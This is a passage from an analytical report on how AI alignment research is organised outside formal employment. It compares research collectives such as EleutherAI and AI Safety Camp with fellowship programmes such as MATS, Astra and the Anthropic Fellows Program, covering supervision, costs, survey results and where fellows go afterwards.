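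By this test, a PIBBSS affiliate in 2024 was still an affiliate, but had the most freedom just after a review and less as the next one approached. A longer term would help more than a promise of independence, because an affiliate with a year left has time to try an unpopular idea and show results before anyone decides on funding. If the contact could veto a new topic mid-term, the affiliate would effectively be an employee.

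Legal status is separate from control over the research topic. A researcher on a fiscal sponsor's payroll is legally an employee but chooses the topic, while a self-employed contractor may have no say in it. An American affiliate's payroll taxes depend on whether the affiliate is an employee or a contractor. To decide which, tax officials look at how much control the payer has, whatever the agreement calls the position.

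Ownership of the results matters most when an affiliate leaves. In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job, while contractors usually keep theirs unless they sign it away. Alignment researchers publish most of their ideas, so the more valuable property may be the code, unpublished results and the right to continue the project. PIBBSS said from the start that it would count affiliates founding new groups or finding independent funding for their agendas as a success. Shai did both, and PIBBSS advertised this to donors. An organisation that needed the agenda for its own research division might be less pleased to see it go, so an affiliate would be wise to agree in writing, before starting, that they can take it with them.

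## Research collectives

Members of a research collective pick their own projects, recruit one another and can leave whenever they like. Most have neither a regular contact nor a six-month review, both of which PIBBSS affiliates had.

The main example is EleutherAI, which Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded in July 2020 as a Discord chat server. They wanted to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had recently announced but not released for others to download and study. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group was interested in alignment from the start, and part of the server was for discussing it.

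### How a project ran on the server

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described the first two years as members. Anyone could join, and people were members if they considered themselves members. A project typically went through these steps:

1. A member got interested in a question, often because of a newly published result, and ran the first experiments alone.
2. If the idea attracted attention, the member recruited volunteers from the server.
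3. Once the plan was clear enough, the member could ask for some of the group's shared computing power, much of it donated by companies.
4. The team discussed the work in a public channel, where anyone passing by could offer advice or join.
5. The team announced the finished result to the whole server.

Members chose their own topics, but they got help only if their idea interested someone else. This hardly matters to a theorist who can work alone, but it can stop someone who wants to train a large model.

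Credit was one of the main rewards for volunteers. The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest English language model available to the public, has 17 authors. The group also released the Pile, a huge training dataset, and a tool for testing language models that many other groups adopted. Phang and colleagues thought the server's light-hearted tone made people more willing to share half-supported guesses and negative results, which researchers often keep to themselves. They had seen people with little background in computer science lead projects within weeks, but they didn't say how many others had tried and given up.

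The main weakness was that volunteers would join a project with enthusiasm, do less and less, and deliver the promised work late or never. Nobody had the job of noticing this, though the person who started the project presumably noticed first, and could do the missing work, find someone else or let the project die. Phang and colleagues thought the group's long-run success depended on finding better ways to reward good contributions.

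Working in public also let outsiders publish the group's ideas first without giving credit. The members decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this. Being beaten to publication would do more harm to someone living on grants, who may need the published result for the next application. Some similar groups were more guarded. BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat, and LAION did much of its research on a second, private server.

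### Why EleutherAI began to employ people

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. *The View from 30,000 Feet* counted 28 papers by members in the previous 18 months, including some to which the group had contributed only a little. But many core members had left for jobs or founded their own organisations, including Leahy and Black, who had started the alignment company Conjecture. According to the announcement, the biggest obstacle was that most contributors couldn't keep doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. More than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time, and the institute had three people in charge and a board of directors.

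This is good evidence that spare time is a poor basis for a research group, but weaker evidence that researchers need a boss, because an independent researcher with a grant can already work full time. EleutherAI could in theory have found each member a grant and left the server as it was. Donors may have found it easier to fund one institute than twenty individuals.

EleutherAI's record in alignment is less encouraging. By late 2022 its members had trained several well-known models, but their interpretability research was still unpublished, and their alignment work consisted largely of blog posts, discussions and a reading group. The group said that it had trained large models because researchers had no access to any, and that it could now study alignment and interpretability as it had originally wanted.

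The type of work may also have mattered. Replicating GPT-3 had a clear goal, and volunteers could divide the work into gathering text, writing code and testing the result. Phang and colleagues compared their method to the development of Linux, in which many people looking at the same code find its bugs quickly. Programmers usually agree that something is a bug once someone has pointed it out, but Wentworth and his critics can't agree on whether his theory has a flaw, and many more readers might not settle the disagreement.

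In late 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Most of its regular researchers seem to be employees, so it is no longer quite a research collective in the sense used here. It has an executive director and heads of interpretability, policy and computing. It still does most of its work on the public server, where it makes little distinction between staff and volunteers. But it now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly watch, and it runs a yearly mentored programme. A beginner who wants to lead a project within weeks would probably do better elsewhere.

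### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a borderline case because each of its teams has a leader. Linsefors sets out the yearly timetable in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Prospective project leaders apply in September and improve their plans with the organisers' help in October. They choose their teams in December, and the teams work online from mid-January to mid-April. Team members commit to at least ten hours a week, or about 130 hours in all. The 2024 camp had 159 participants and two staff.

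Project leads can be quite inexperienced. AI Safety Camp accepts leads who have completed one year of a doctorate or taken part in an earlier camp. In a discussion of the camp's finances, an organiser explained that leads don't have to be mentors. They propose a project, write a plan and do a share of the work, which the organiser considered much easier than general mentoring. The organisers accept most projects that have a sensible plan and a coherent account of how the work could reduce the risk from AI.

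The help members get depends heavily on their lead. In 2025 Abram Demski, an experienced alignment theorist, gave a talk most weeks and met each of his four team members individually. That is more regular contact than PIBBSS promised its salaried affiliates. Two of the four became coauthors of his paper. Half of another team worked mainly on individual projects and met weekly to discuss them.

Established groups can also use the camp to find volunteers. Groundless, an alignment group, recruited for three projects in the 2026 camp. One, on designing software to help researchers think, had also run the year before.

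### Finished, changed and abandoned projects

AI Safety Camp's project lists allow a rough count of how many projects disappear. For 2024, the camp invited applications to 29 projects, and 26 were running in January. For 2025, it advertised 32, two of which still needed a lead. Its report on that year's results covers 27 projects, including those two and one that wasn't on the original list. Six of the 32 (19%) are missing from the report. They may have failed to recruit a team, merged with another project or ended without anything to report.

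Some of the 27 were also unfinished. A team with 23 listed members studying how neural networks handle differential equations had only preliminary results. Another team got stuck training a tool it needed and proposed an experiment that someone else could do instead. Publishing unfinished work like this is useful because it can save other researchers from starting from scratch.

The lists also show that leads could change their topic. Sohaib Imran advertised a project on whether AI systems exploit flaws in their training goals, but his team's paper was about whether language models revise their beliefs consistently when they get new evidence. A project on safety in different languages turned into a survey of ways to edit a model's internal concepts. Team members had joined for the advertised topic, and if they disagreed with a change, they could only try to persuade the lead or leave.

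### What Arb Research measured

The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies from about 250 people. It also traced the careers of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp.

Of the 101, 21 had published work on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. That would be only 1.6% of all participants if nobody who ignored the survey had changed direction. Arb estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants had changed direction.

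The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, or $600 to $3,000 for each of about 100 participants. The table shows Arb's resulting costs per new researcher.

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb used the two middle figures, $12,000 and $30,000, as its main estimate. For comparison, it calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning new skills cost $53,000 per person per year. At the survey's most cautious rate of 1.6%, a new researcher would cost about $37,000 to $187,000.

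None of these figures includes the participants' time. If 100 people each work 130 hours and an hour is worth $25, they contribute $325,000, which adds between $32,500 and $65,000 to the cost per new researcher. Donors don't pay for this time, and many participants may enjoy the work, but the unpaid time is a large part of why the camp looks so cheap.

The estimate also rests on only eight people, so chance alone would allow a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Arb had no comparison group, and applicants were already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. Arb didn't assess the quality of anyone's research. It disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp, though the lead investigator worked independently. One director, Gavin Leech, was among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal.

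Arb assumed that established researchers got no lasting benefit from the camp, so its evaluation measured how well the camp brings newcomers into the field. It did not measure whether a team improves the work of independent researchers who would otherwise work alone.

### The camp's funding

By January 2024 AI Safety Camp did not have enough money for another edition. A former participant had given €5,000 and five other donors had offered $7,000, but even a minimal version needed $28,000. Someone who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund explained in a comment why they had recommended against a grant. They were happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the newer project leads were markedly worse and liked only a small fraction of the projects. If they were right, Arb's figures may make the later camps look better than they were, because the 101 people Arb traced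 had attended earlier ones.

Another commenter compared the camp unfavourably with MATS and doubted that the camp still attracted the best people. An organiser replied that the camp deliberately has a lower bar than selective full-time programmes so it can find people those programmes miss, and that some participants had gone on to MATS. The organiser also admitted that the camp could do more to help leads improve their projects if it had more staff.

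The appeal raised enough to pay the two organisers for one more year, and the camp has since run in 2025 and 2026. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp said $40,000, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay for 25 projects. At the 2024 average of about six people per project, that is roughly $400 per person, without stipends.

The same appeal mentioned $1.4 million in grants that projects had won after starting at the camp. Two projects received about two thirds of it. One of these, with $305,000, belongs to Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the camp, according to its fundraising page on Manifund. The total shows that a few projects attracted serious money, but it shows very little about the typical team.

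In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 by 6 March 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations, but with 41 days left nobody had pledged anything. It isn't clear whether the camp has since raised the money.

### Reputation instead of a supervisor

A collective gives its members a great deal of flexibility, but the colleagues they rely on are also free to leave. A volunteer can drop a dull task at short notice, and the colleague who needed it done may lose a month.

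Feedback depends on who chooses to respond. On a busy server, a question about a popular method may get several expert answers, while a strange new theory may get none. So an independent researcher with an unusual agenda, who may need criticism most, is the least likely to get it. Usually nobody manages the work unless a project's leader does.

Reputation mostly takes the place of accountability. On a public server, future collaborators and employers can look up who solved a problem and who disappeared. This probably motivates newcomers who hope for a job, but it isn't accountability in the sense used here, because nobody has to report to anyone. A collective comes closest to real accountability when a project's leader leaves someone off a paper, or when the people in charge of the shared computers refuse a request.

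Reputation doesn't seem to be enough to keep volunteers committed, since it didn't stop EleutherAI's from gradually leaving. When AI Safety Camp let people join two teams, they usually dropped out of one, so the organisers limited everyone to one team. The camp says its stipends, $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, are meant both to keep people committed and to free them from side jobs.

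A collective might work better for researchers with grants, because they have time to do what they promise and a funder who will eventually ask what they did. The collective would give them colleagues and perhaps computing power. But many of EleutherAI's volunteers had other jobs and many of the camp's participants were newcomers, so their experience doesn't show how well a collective works for researchers with grants.

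Someone could fairly easily find out how often projects in an open collective fail, because EleutherAI's old discussions are public and searchable. They could list every project that got its own channel and check which ones led to a paper, a program or a model. Projects abandoned before they got a channel would be harder to find, but even a partial count would be better than the members' impressions.

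## Supervision in fellowship cohorts

Fellowship cohorts, unlike open collectives, have someone whose job includes finding out why a participant has lost interest. The programme divides the work of a good supervisor among several people. A mentor, usually a senior researcher with a job elsewhere, judges the research, and a research manager on the programme's staff keeps it moving. The other fellows criticise it over lunch and in informal talks. A final presentation gives everyone a deadline for having something to show.

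MATS, the main example in alignment, started in late 2021. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The autumn cohort, which ended on 4 December, was the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year. MATS offered its members housing, meals, travel, $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing.

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 what they would have done without the programme, 24% chose independent alignment research with no mentor. MATS's report on that cohort is therefore a useful source on how supervision affects fellows who would otherwise have worked alone, although it combines their answers with everyone else's.

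### Choosing a mentor

MATS chooses mentors, then lets them choose fellows. In winter 2023–24 its leaders considered how much a mentor's agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the mentor would otherwise be doing. They then divided the places among the mentors, and might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a new mentor a first. People applied to particular mentors, who set their own tests. Neel Nanda asked for about ten hours' work on a small open problem in interpretability. David Dalrymple asked applicants to give their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and explain why they preferred it. MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

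Choosing a mentor largely means choosing a subject. Mentors in that cohort usually shaped their fellows' projects without dictating them, though some assigned a topic or offered a list of topics. A group at New York University let fellows propose their own projects if they matched a mentor's interests.

MATS limits which questions fellows can work on when it chooses mentors, before anyone applies. It estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, and recognised that a programme with 60 fellows could steer the field unintentionally. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the subject of 37% of the cohort's final talks. MATS thought this was too much and planned to take fewer mentors in that area. Even a researcher with a good agenda is unlikely to get in if it interests none of the mentors.

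### One fellow's twelve weeks

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, the newest detailed account of the programme, is by a fellow who worked on Team Shard from January to March 2026. The team's mentors were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The fellow's week centred on a Thursday morning meeting, where the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results with the mentors and plan the next week. They sometimes learned that they had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. The team had lunch together afterwards, and Fridays felt like limbo to the fellow.

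The mentors were mostly busy between Thursdays but sometimes had time to answer questions online. The team also had a research manager, a role the fellow compared to a life coach who specialises in research. Casual dinner conversation with other fellows happened to save the pair from pursuing two good ideas that other people were already working on. Someone working alone might not have found this out until the other papers appeared.

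Team Shard spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring ideas with small experiments. One fellow thought most teams spent at most two weeks on this before settling on a project. MATS's *Winter 2026* explains that fellows normally submit a research plan midway through the programme and present their results at a symposium at the end. MATS (2025) reported that ten teams gave talks at the summer 2025 symposium and all 98 fellows contributed to a poster session.

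The fellow worked from about nine in the morning until eleven or midnight on weekdays, with breaks, and thought most others worked 10 to 12 hours a day and part of the weekend. MATS makes these hours easier by providing meals and housing and taking care of errands. The long hours complicate any comparison with people outside the programme, because someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 has 50% more time for research, even if the mentor contributes nothing.

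MATS also paid for more computing than the fellow had expected to need. It budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, and the pair asked for another $3,000. The fellow had assumed that a salary would cover the same experiments without MATS, but now doubted it.

### How MATS created the research manager

MATS initially offered fellows optional coaching, called Scholar Support, on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches rarely met the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so problems they shared were hard to spot.

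In autumn 2023, a member of MATS's London staff and the mentor Ethan Perez tried an arrangement in which the staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's fellows. They discussed the project's progress, obstacles and computing needs, and any feedback the fellow had for Perez. Perez then received a short written report. He told MATS that the notes gave him almost all the value of individual check-ins, and that he wished they had started sooner. MATS made this arrangement its main form of support the following winter.

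Cameron Holmes managed fellows in London in 2025 and describes the job in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress and well-being, set goals and prepare for the next meeting with the mentor. Follow-up, such as commenting on drafts and grant applications, took about another hour per fellow. Holmes mostly left research supervision to the mentors but tried to challenge fellows' plans, because too much support and too little criticism early on can lead someone to run uninformative experiments.

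Holmes found that this didn't always take a deep understanding of the research, since questions about priorities and uncertainties helped in any field. But in winter 2023–24, 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

*Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, by another of MATS's managers, describes a stricter division of work between mentor and manager. By default, the mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only research, and the manager helps with everything else, including sleep. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours of communication a week, so how much expert attention a fellow gets evidently depends a good deal on the mentor.

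Dividing the roles partly solves a problem PIBBSS affiliates had, which was that the person who helped them might also judge them. MATS's mentors help decide who can stay on, and sometimes advise outside funders, so fellows have a reason to hide their difficulties from them. Fellows can take these difficulties to the manager instead, but the manager also reports to the mentor. Holmes removed anything sensitive from the notes before sharing them, while one mentor told MATS it was useful to hear from someone else in case a fellow was leaving something out. Fellows therefore have to trust the manager to know what to pass on.

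MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* promises that managers give fellows "structure and accountability". In the stricter sense used here, the accountability comes mainly from the decision about who can stay on after the main programme, because a fellow can ignore a weekly reminder without consequence. Mentors are accountable too. According to MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, staff consider fellows' ratings, along with research and career results, when they evaluate returning mentors.

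### What fellows got from research management

MATS surveyed fellows and mentors at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, and 56 fellows replied. The first row of the table gives averages and the others give medians.

| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending research management | 7.9/10 | 7.7/10 |
| Extra work accomplished because of it | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over ten weeks | 10 | 4 |
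| Grant they would have accepted instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Fellows said their managers had helped them set goals, follow up on tasks they were putting off, resolve conflicts within a team and avoid burnout. One got help with cloud computing, and another realised through these conversations that they were almost constantly short of sleep. An experienced researcher working solo got little from the meetings and didn't need a manager to stay on track. Established independent researchers may be more like that fellow than like the enthusiastic beginners.

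The estimates are hard to reconcile. Ten hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week, yet the median fellow reported getting 10% more done. Managers may mostly have helped fellows spend their time on better things, as several comments suggest, or fellows may be unable to judge how a weekly conversation affected their output.

If the valuations are right, research management was worth roughly what it cost. The fellows' valuations total $95,810 and the mentors' $88,000, or about $184,000 together. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, estimates about six fellows per manager, so 56 fellows would need nine or ten managers. If each manager cost $100,000 a year, ten would cost about $192,000 for ten weeks. A donor who cares more about the research than the fellows do would put the value higher.

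Filan also gives a newer average, by which fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done. At that rate, six fellows together gain slightly more than one extra fellow's output. Filan considers it plausible, but not obvious, that these numbers can be taken at face value. A few very grateful people can raise an average like this a lot. One former fellow replied to Filan and his colleagues that a manager had improved the fellow's productivity and prospects by more than 100%.

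It's not clear that the new role helped fellows more than the old coaching had. Fellows in summer 2023 valued Scholar Support at between $750 and $3,700, according to a summary of MATS's report on that cohort, and the later median of $1,000 is within that range. Mentors benefited more clearly, because they now got regular news of their fellows' problems. More than half of the mentors who answered said they would probably not have spent the extra time with fellows themselves.

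The median fellow rated research management a small part of MATS's value, and mentorship and the office significant parts. 38% of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable element, and half of the rest chose their peers. Former fellows gave similar answers in a later MATS survey. The mentors they found less useful generally had little time or little mentoring experience.

### The extension

After ten weeks, many fellows had only just started to make progress. According to MATS's report on its 2024 extension, 36 of them continued for about four months, from April to July. To continue, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, in most cases, a grant from an outside funder. About 16 worked from LISA's office in London, four from FAR.Labs in Berkeley and 16 remotely. They had much less supervision than before, with mentors meeting them less often and MATS imposing almost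 no formal structure.

About 75% of the cohort published their results, whether as a paper, a blog post or software. MATS gives two incompatible accounts of how many had conference papers. In one place, it reports that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the cohort. In another, it reports that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. Fellows were evenly divided over whether their output had fallen short of, met or exceeded their goals.

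These fellows had recently lost most of their close supervision, so their opinions are especially relevant to anyone considering independent research. They liked the freedom and having fewer scheduled events. But some felt isolated, and they suggested soft deadlines, optional group discussions and more contact for people working remotely. They also found research managers more helpful than they had during the main programme, largely because their mentors were now less involved. Inexperienced fellows didn't always know what to ask a manager for, and some wanted managers to take more initiative.

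Lighter supervision also meant that one group missed a useful introduction. The group built on an earlier fellow's research without knowing that fellow, and MATS thought meeting early on could have saved the group several weeks.

The findings come mainly from two surveys with 16 and 18 replies, and most respondents to the first were based in London. Fellows who had become discouraged at home may have been less likely to answer, so the surveys may understate how common isolation was.

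The extension has since become the larger part of MATS. It now lasts 6 to 12 months, pays $7,680 a month and admits more than 80% of fellows. In January 2026, when it admitted about 75%, MATS (2026) calculated that the extension made up roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. A typical fellow therefore spends a few months under close supervision and a longer period working with what MATS calls high autonomy.

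MATS also funds the extension, which spares fellows the gap in income that grantees complain about. It bases its decisions on mentors' endorsements and double-blind reviews of fellows' milestones. Previously, fellows usually had to convince an outside funder as well. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it for their 2024 extension. MATS alone now controls fellows' stipends, desks and access to mentors.

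*MATS fellow selection (2026)*, an unsigned and apparently machine-written analysis of the programme's data, found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of evidence MATS uses, research plan grades and mentors' evaluations. If that is right, the outcome for a borderline fellow may depend heavily on how MATS weighs them. A blind review still protects fellows who did good work but got on badly with their mentor.

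### Whose question is it?

Other fellowships also combine mentors with managers or regular reports, but they differ in how much choice they give fellows. The table shows recent terms, with stipends converted to monthly figures.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend per month | Source of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks, usually extended by 6–12 months | $5,000, plus housing and meals | Developed with the mentor |
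| Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | $8,400 | Pitched by the host organisation, settled with the mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | About $16,700 | Pitched by mentors, within the company's priorities |
| AI Alignment Foundation | 8 weeks | About $6,500 | Direction set by the organisers |

Fellows in Constellation's Astra programme have one weekly meeting with a senior researcher and another with a research manager. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations pitch projects to new fellows, who choose one with their mentors. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* asks applicants to the strategy and governance stream to be able to handle "difficult and unscoped problems", so fellows in that stream probably have more room to define their own projects. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working there with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became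 *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop.

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays the most, and its projects are the closest to its host's interests. Anthropic originally planned for 10 to 15 fellows to spend six months on mentor-led projects in selected areas. Fellows now choose from mentors' ideas and shape the project with the mentors, but Anthropic still wants the questions to match its research priorities. Anthropic says over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. The fellows aren't employees, but if choosing the topic distinguishes an affiliate from an employee, the fellowship is closer to a short research job than to independent work.

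The AI Alignment Foundation's fellowship has the closest supervision. AE Studio, which helps run it, offered six places for eight weeks from September 2026. A research manager works with each team every day, and AE Studio's alignment researchers set the direction, emphasising neglected approaches. Each team must write a LessWrong post and present its work at a demonstration day in Los Angeles. Fellows can work from home, so the programme suits someone who can't move and would rather have a manager than choose their own research question.

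The PIBBSS summer fellowship takes people who already know how to do research, most of them with a doctorate or more. In 2024 it brought them to LISA for three months, gave them mentors from alignment, and required regular reports and a final talk. The 12 projects were unusually varied. A mathematics professor from Toronto worked on the statistics of learning, one fellow looked for ways to test language models for consciousness, and a journalist studied the field to write about it. PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the results 7 out of 10 or higher, but also that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and that the group hadn't become close enough. An experienced academic probably needs someone who knows which alignment problems matter more than they need help with planning.

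A fellow can also arrive with a question and then look for a mentor. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes nine weeks at Pivotal, a London programme, by a fellow with a legal background who wanted to study AI companies' liability for harm, especially under British law. A research manager helped look for a mentor, but three or four promising people weren't available, and the fellow found someone only near the start of the programme. The fellow spent the first three weeks narrowing the question. In the middle weeks, the fellow circulated drafts and joined sessions where the others criticised three people's work at a time. These showed where non-lawyers got lost. The fellow finished a paper by the end.

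Pivotal applicants now apply directly to a mentor, as they do at MATS. This avoids a last-minute search and makes the mentor more likely to know the subject. But this makes it harder to get in with a question that no mentor has thought of.

### Refine

In 2022 the alignment company Conjecture used its incubator, Refine, to try to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, rather than recruits for existing ones. The other programmes mostly avoid this. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual in alignment. Unlike MATS fellows, the five participants didn't each have a mentor to follow. Shimi mostly discussed his own ideas about the alignment problem with them and gave feedback on theirs.

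In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training first. The five had also published about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

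Shimi blamed the failure partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat servers that effective altruists and rationalists used, so he had little chance of reaching linguists or sociologists. He thought he should also have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, change their minds and cope with the insecurity of independent research. He also thought he should have spent more time early in the programme surveying the field and challenging participants' assumptions.

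Shimi ended Refine after one cohort, partly because of the score. Running it properly would also have taken more effort, and MATS and PIBBSS now offered much of what had been missing when he planned it. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new agendas, because it left the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to somebody else. He had a team at Conjecture working on that question and thought his time was better spent there.

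A commenter in a later discussion thought zero out of five was too harsh. The commenter argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a completely new direction, and that the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another person proposed asking experienced researchers whether participants were well on the way to developing promising ideas.

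The arithmetic supports the first commenter. If a very good incubator gave each participant a 10% chance of founding a radically new agenda, there would be a 59% chance that all five participants failed. Even at 20% each, the chance would be about a third. Refine's result is therefore weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. The same odds make a second cohort hard to justify, because an organiser might have to run several before learning anything from the score. The proposed softer test would produce an answer sooner, but it would depend on established researchers recognising a promising idea that is unlike their own.

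### Research that fits into a few months

A weekly meeting is most useful when there is something new to discuss each week. The Team Shard fellow learned to run an experiment on 32 processors for half an hour instead of two processors for eight hours, and could test several ideas before the next Thursday meeting. A theorist may have only failed definitions to show for weeks of work, and pressure to present something could push them towards an easier problem.

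Theoretical research can still work in a cohort if someone has already developed the agenda. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, told MATS that mentoring had led to several valuable posts and to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. At PIBBSS, Magdalena Wache wrote up a detailed mathematical treatment of causality at different levels of abstraction, and PIBBSS was impressed by how quickly she made it publishable. A mentor can tell within weeks whether such work is going well, because they know what the theory is supposed to do.

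Ten weeks is short even for work on an established agenda. Far fewer MATS mentors than expected said the programme had advanced their own agenda, and MATS thought new mentors had hoped for more than anyone could achieve in that time. Most fellows in the 2024 extension felt they were far from publishable results when the main programme ended.

A researcher starting a new agenda has no mentor who already understands it and no obvious milestone for week five. Wentworth spent two years mostly on one mathematical tool, about ten times the length of a ten-week programme. The people who discussed Refine's score agreed that the programme had been too short. But the commenter who defended its results thought a much longer one would be very demanding to run. They would want to run one only if it were flexible enough that participants would be at least as productive as they would be elsewhere.

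## What fellows do afterwards

After a fellowship, fellows may continue independently with better skills and contacts, find a job, or leave the field. Among former fellows from MATS's early cohorts who answered a survey in 2024, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were researching it independently. Newer figures from MATS and other programmes mostly count everyone working in AI safety together, so it's no longer clear how many fellows stay independent.

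### The MATS survey of 2024

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, one of whom (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected the figure because two of the five people it had counted hadn't finished the programme in time and two others had answered too late to be included. The category is also fuzzy, since of the three former fellows who eventually chose it, two did pretraining work at Anthropic, according to MATS, but the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

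Of the 72 respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS also reported that for 78% of respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. That can't be 78% of all 72, since only 68% had published anything, and it combines people who were fairly sure with people who only thought it possible. Eight percent said MATS had made their publication much better.

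Among former MATS fellows, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. This is encouraging for shared offices, which can provide peers without recruiting mentors. But MATS had selected these peers and put them through the same programme at the same time, so people who only share an office may be less useful to each other.

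Contacts made through MATS seem to have helped some people keep working independently. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, though 46% still wanted more introductions to collaborators. One former fellow had about ten project ideas to pursue independently. Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said connections made at MATS had made a huge difference. A third had tried living on short-term grants and now found it too stressful.

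In a survey near the end of the 2024 extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who responded hoped to join an existing organisation, as their first or second choice. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 fellows told MATS what they were doing. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates and three had no paid position. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

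Six of the extension fellows who replied, or a third, were doing independent research, while about a quarter of their original cohort had expected to do it without MATS. Six people are too few to show a trend, but the programme didn't lead everyone out of independent research, and some of the six were probably independent because they couldn't get the job they wanted.

### The figures since then

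By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers. MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active.

The 80% is close to the 78% from 2024, which combined employed and independent researchers. The newer figure doesn't separate the two groups, so the independent share could have risen from 29%, or fallen to almost nothing, without changing the total.

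MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, a response rate of about 28% if the 446 fellows are roughly the right base. An analysis published with MATS's selection data describes the survey as opt-in and treats its results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from being easier to hire, which matters less to someone who doesn't want a job. The analysis also breaks down employers by cohort, but these figures are hard to believe because they put 94% of the latest cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies.

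Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at places such as Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. A 2026 call for applications by bruce, a forum user, instead says that 80% "landed" full-time roles after Astra, which could include people who have since left them. Placement is part of Astra's purpose. Constellation expects many fellows to join participating organisations, connects others with employers, and advises those who want to start an organisation.

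The Anthropic Fellows Program leads even more directly to a job. According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), Anthropic announced in December 2025 that 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full-time and 80% had published their work as papers. Anthropic had originally planned 10 to 15 places, so 40% was probably four to six people. More than 200 fellows have now taken part. In its latest announcement, Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows have joined it to work on safety and over 65% of all fellows have published.

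The hiring rate has therefore held up as the programme has grown. The publication rate has fallen, even though the newer figure seems to include any published work, not just papers. Some recent fellows may still be writing up their results. Anthropic hasn't reached its original goal of having every fellow produce a paper as first or joint first author.

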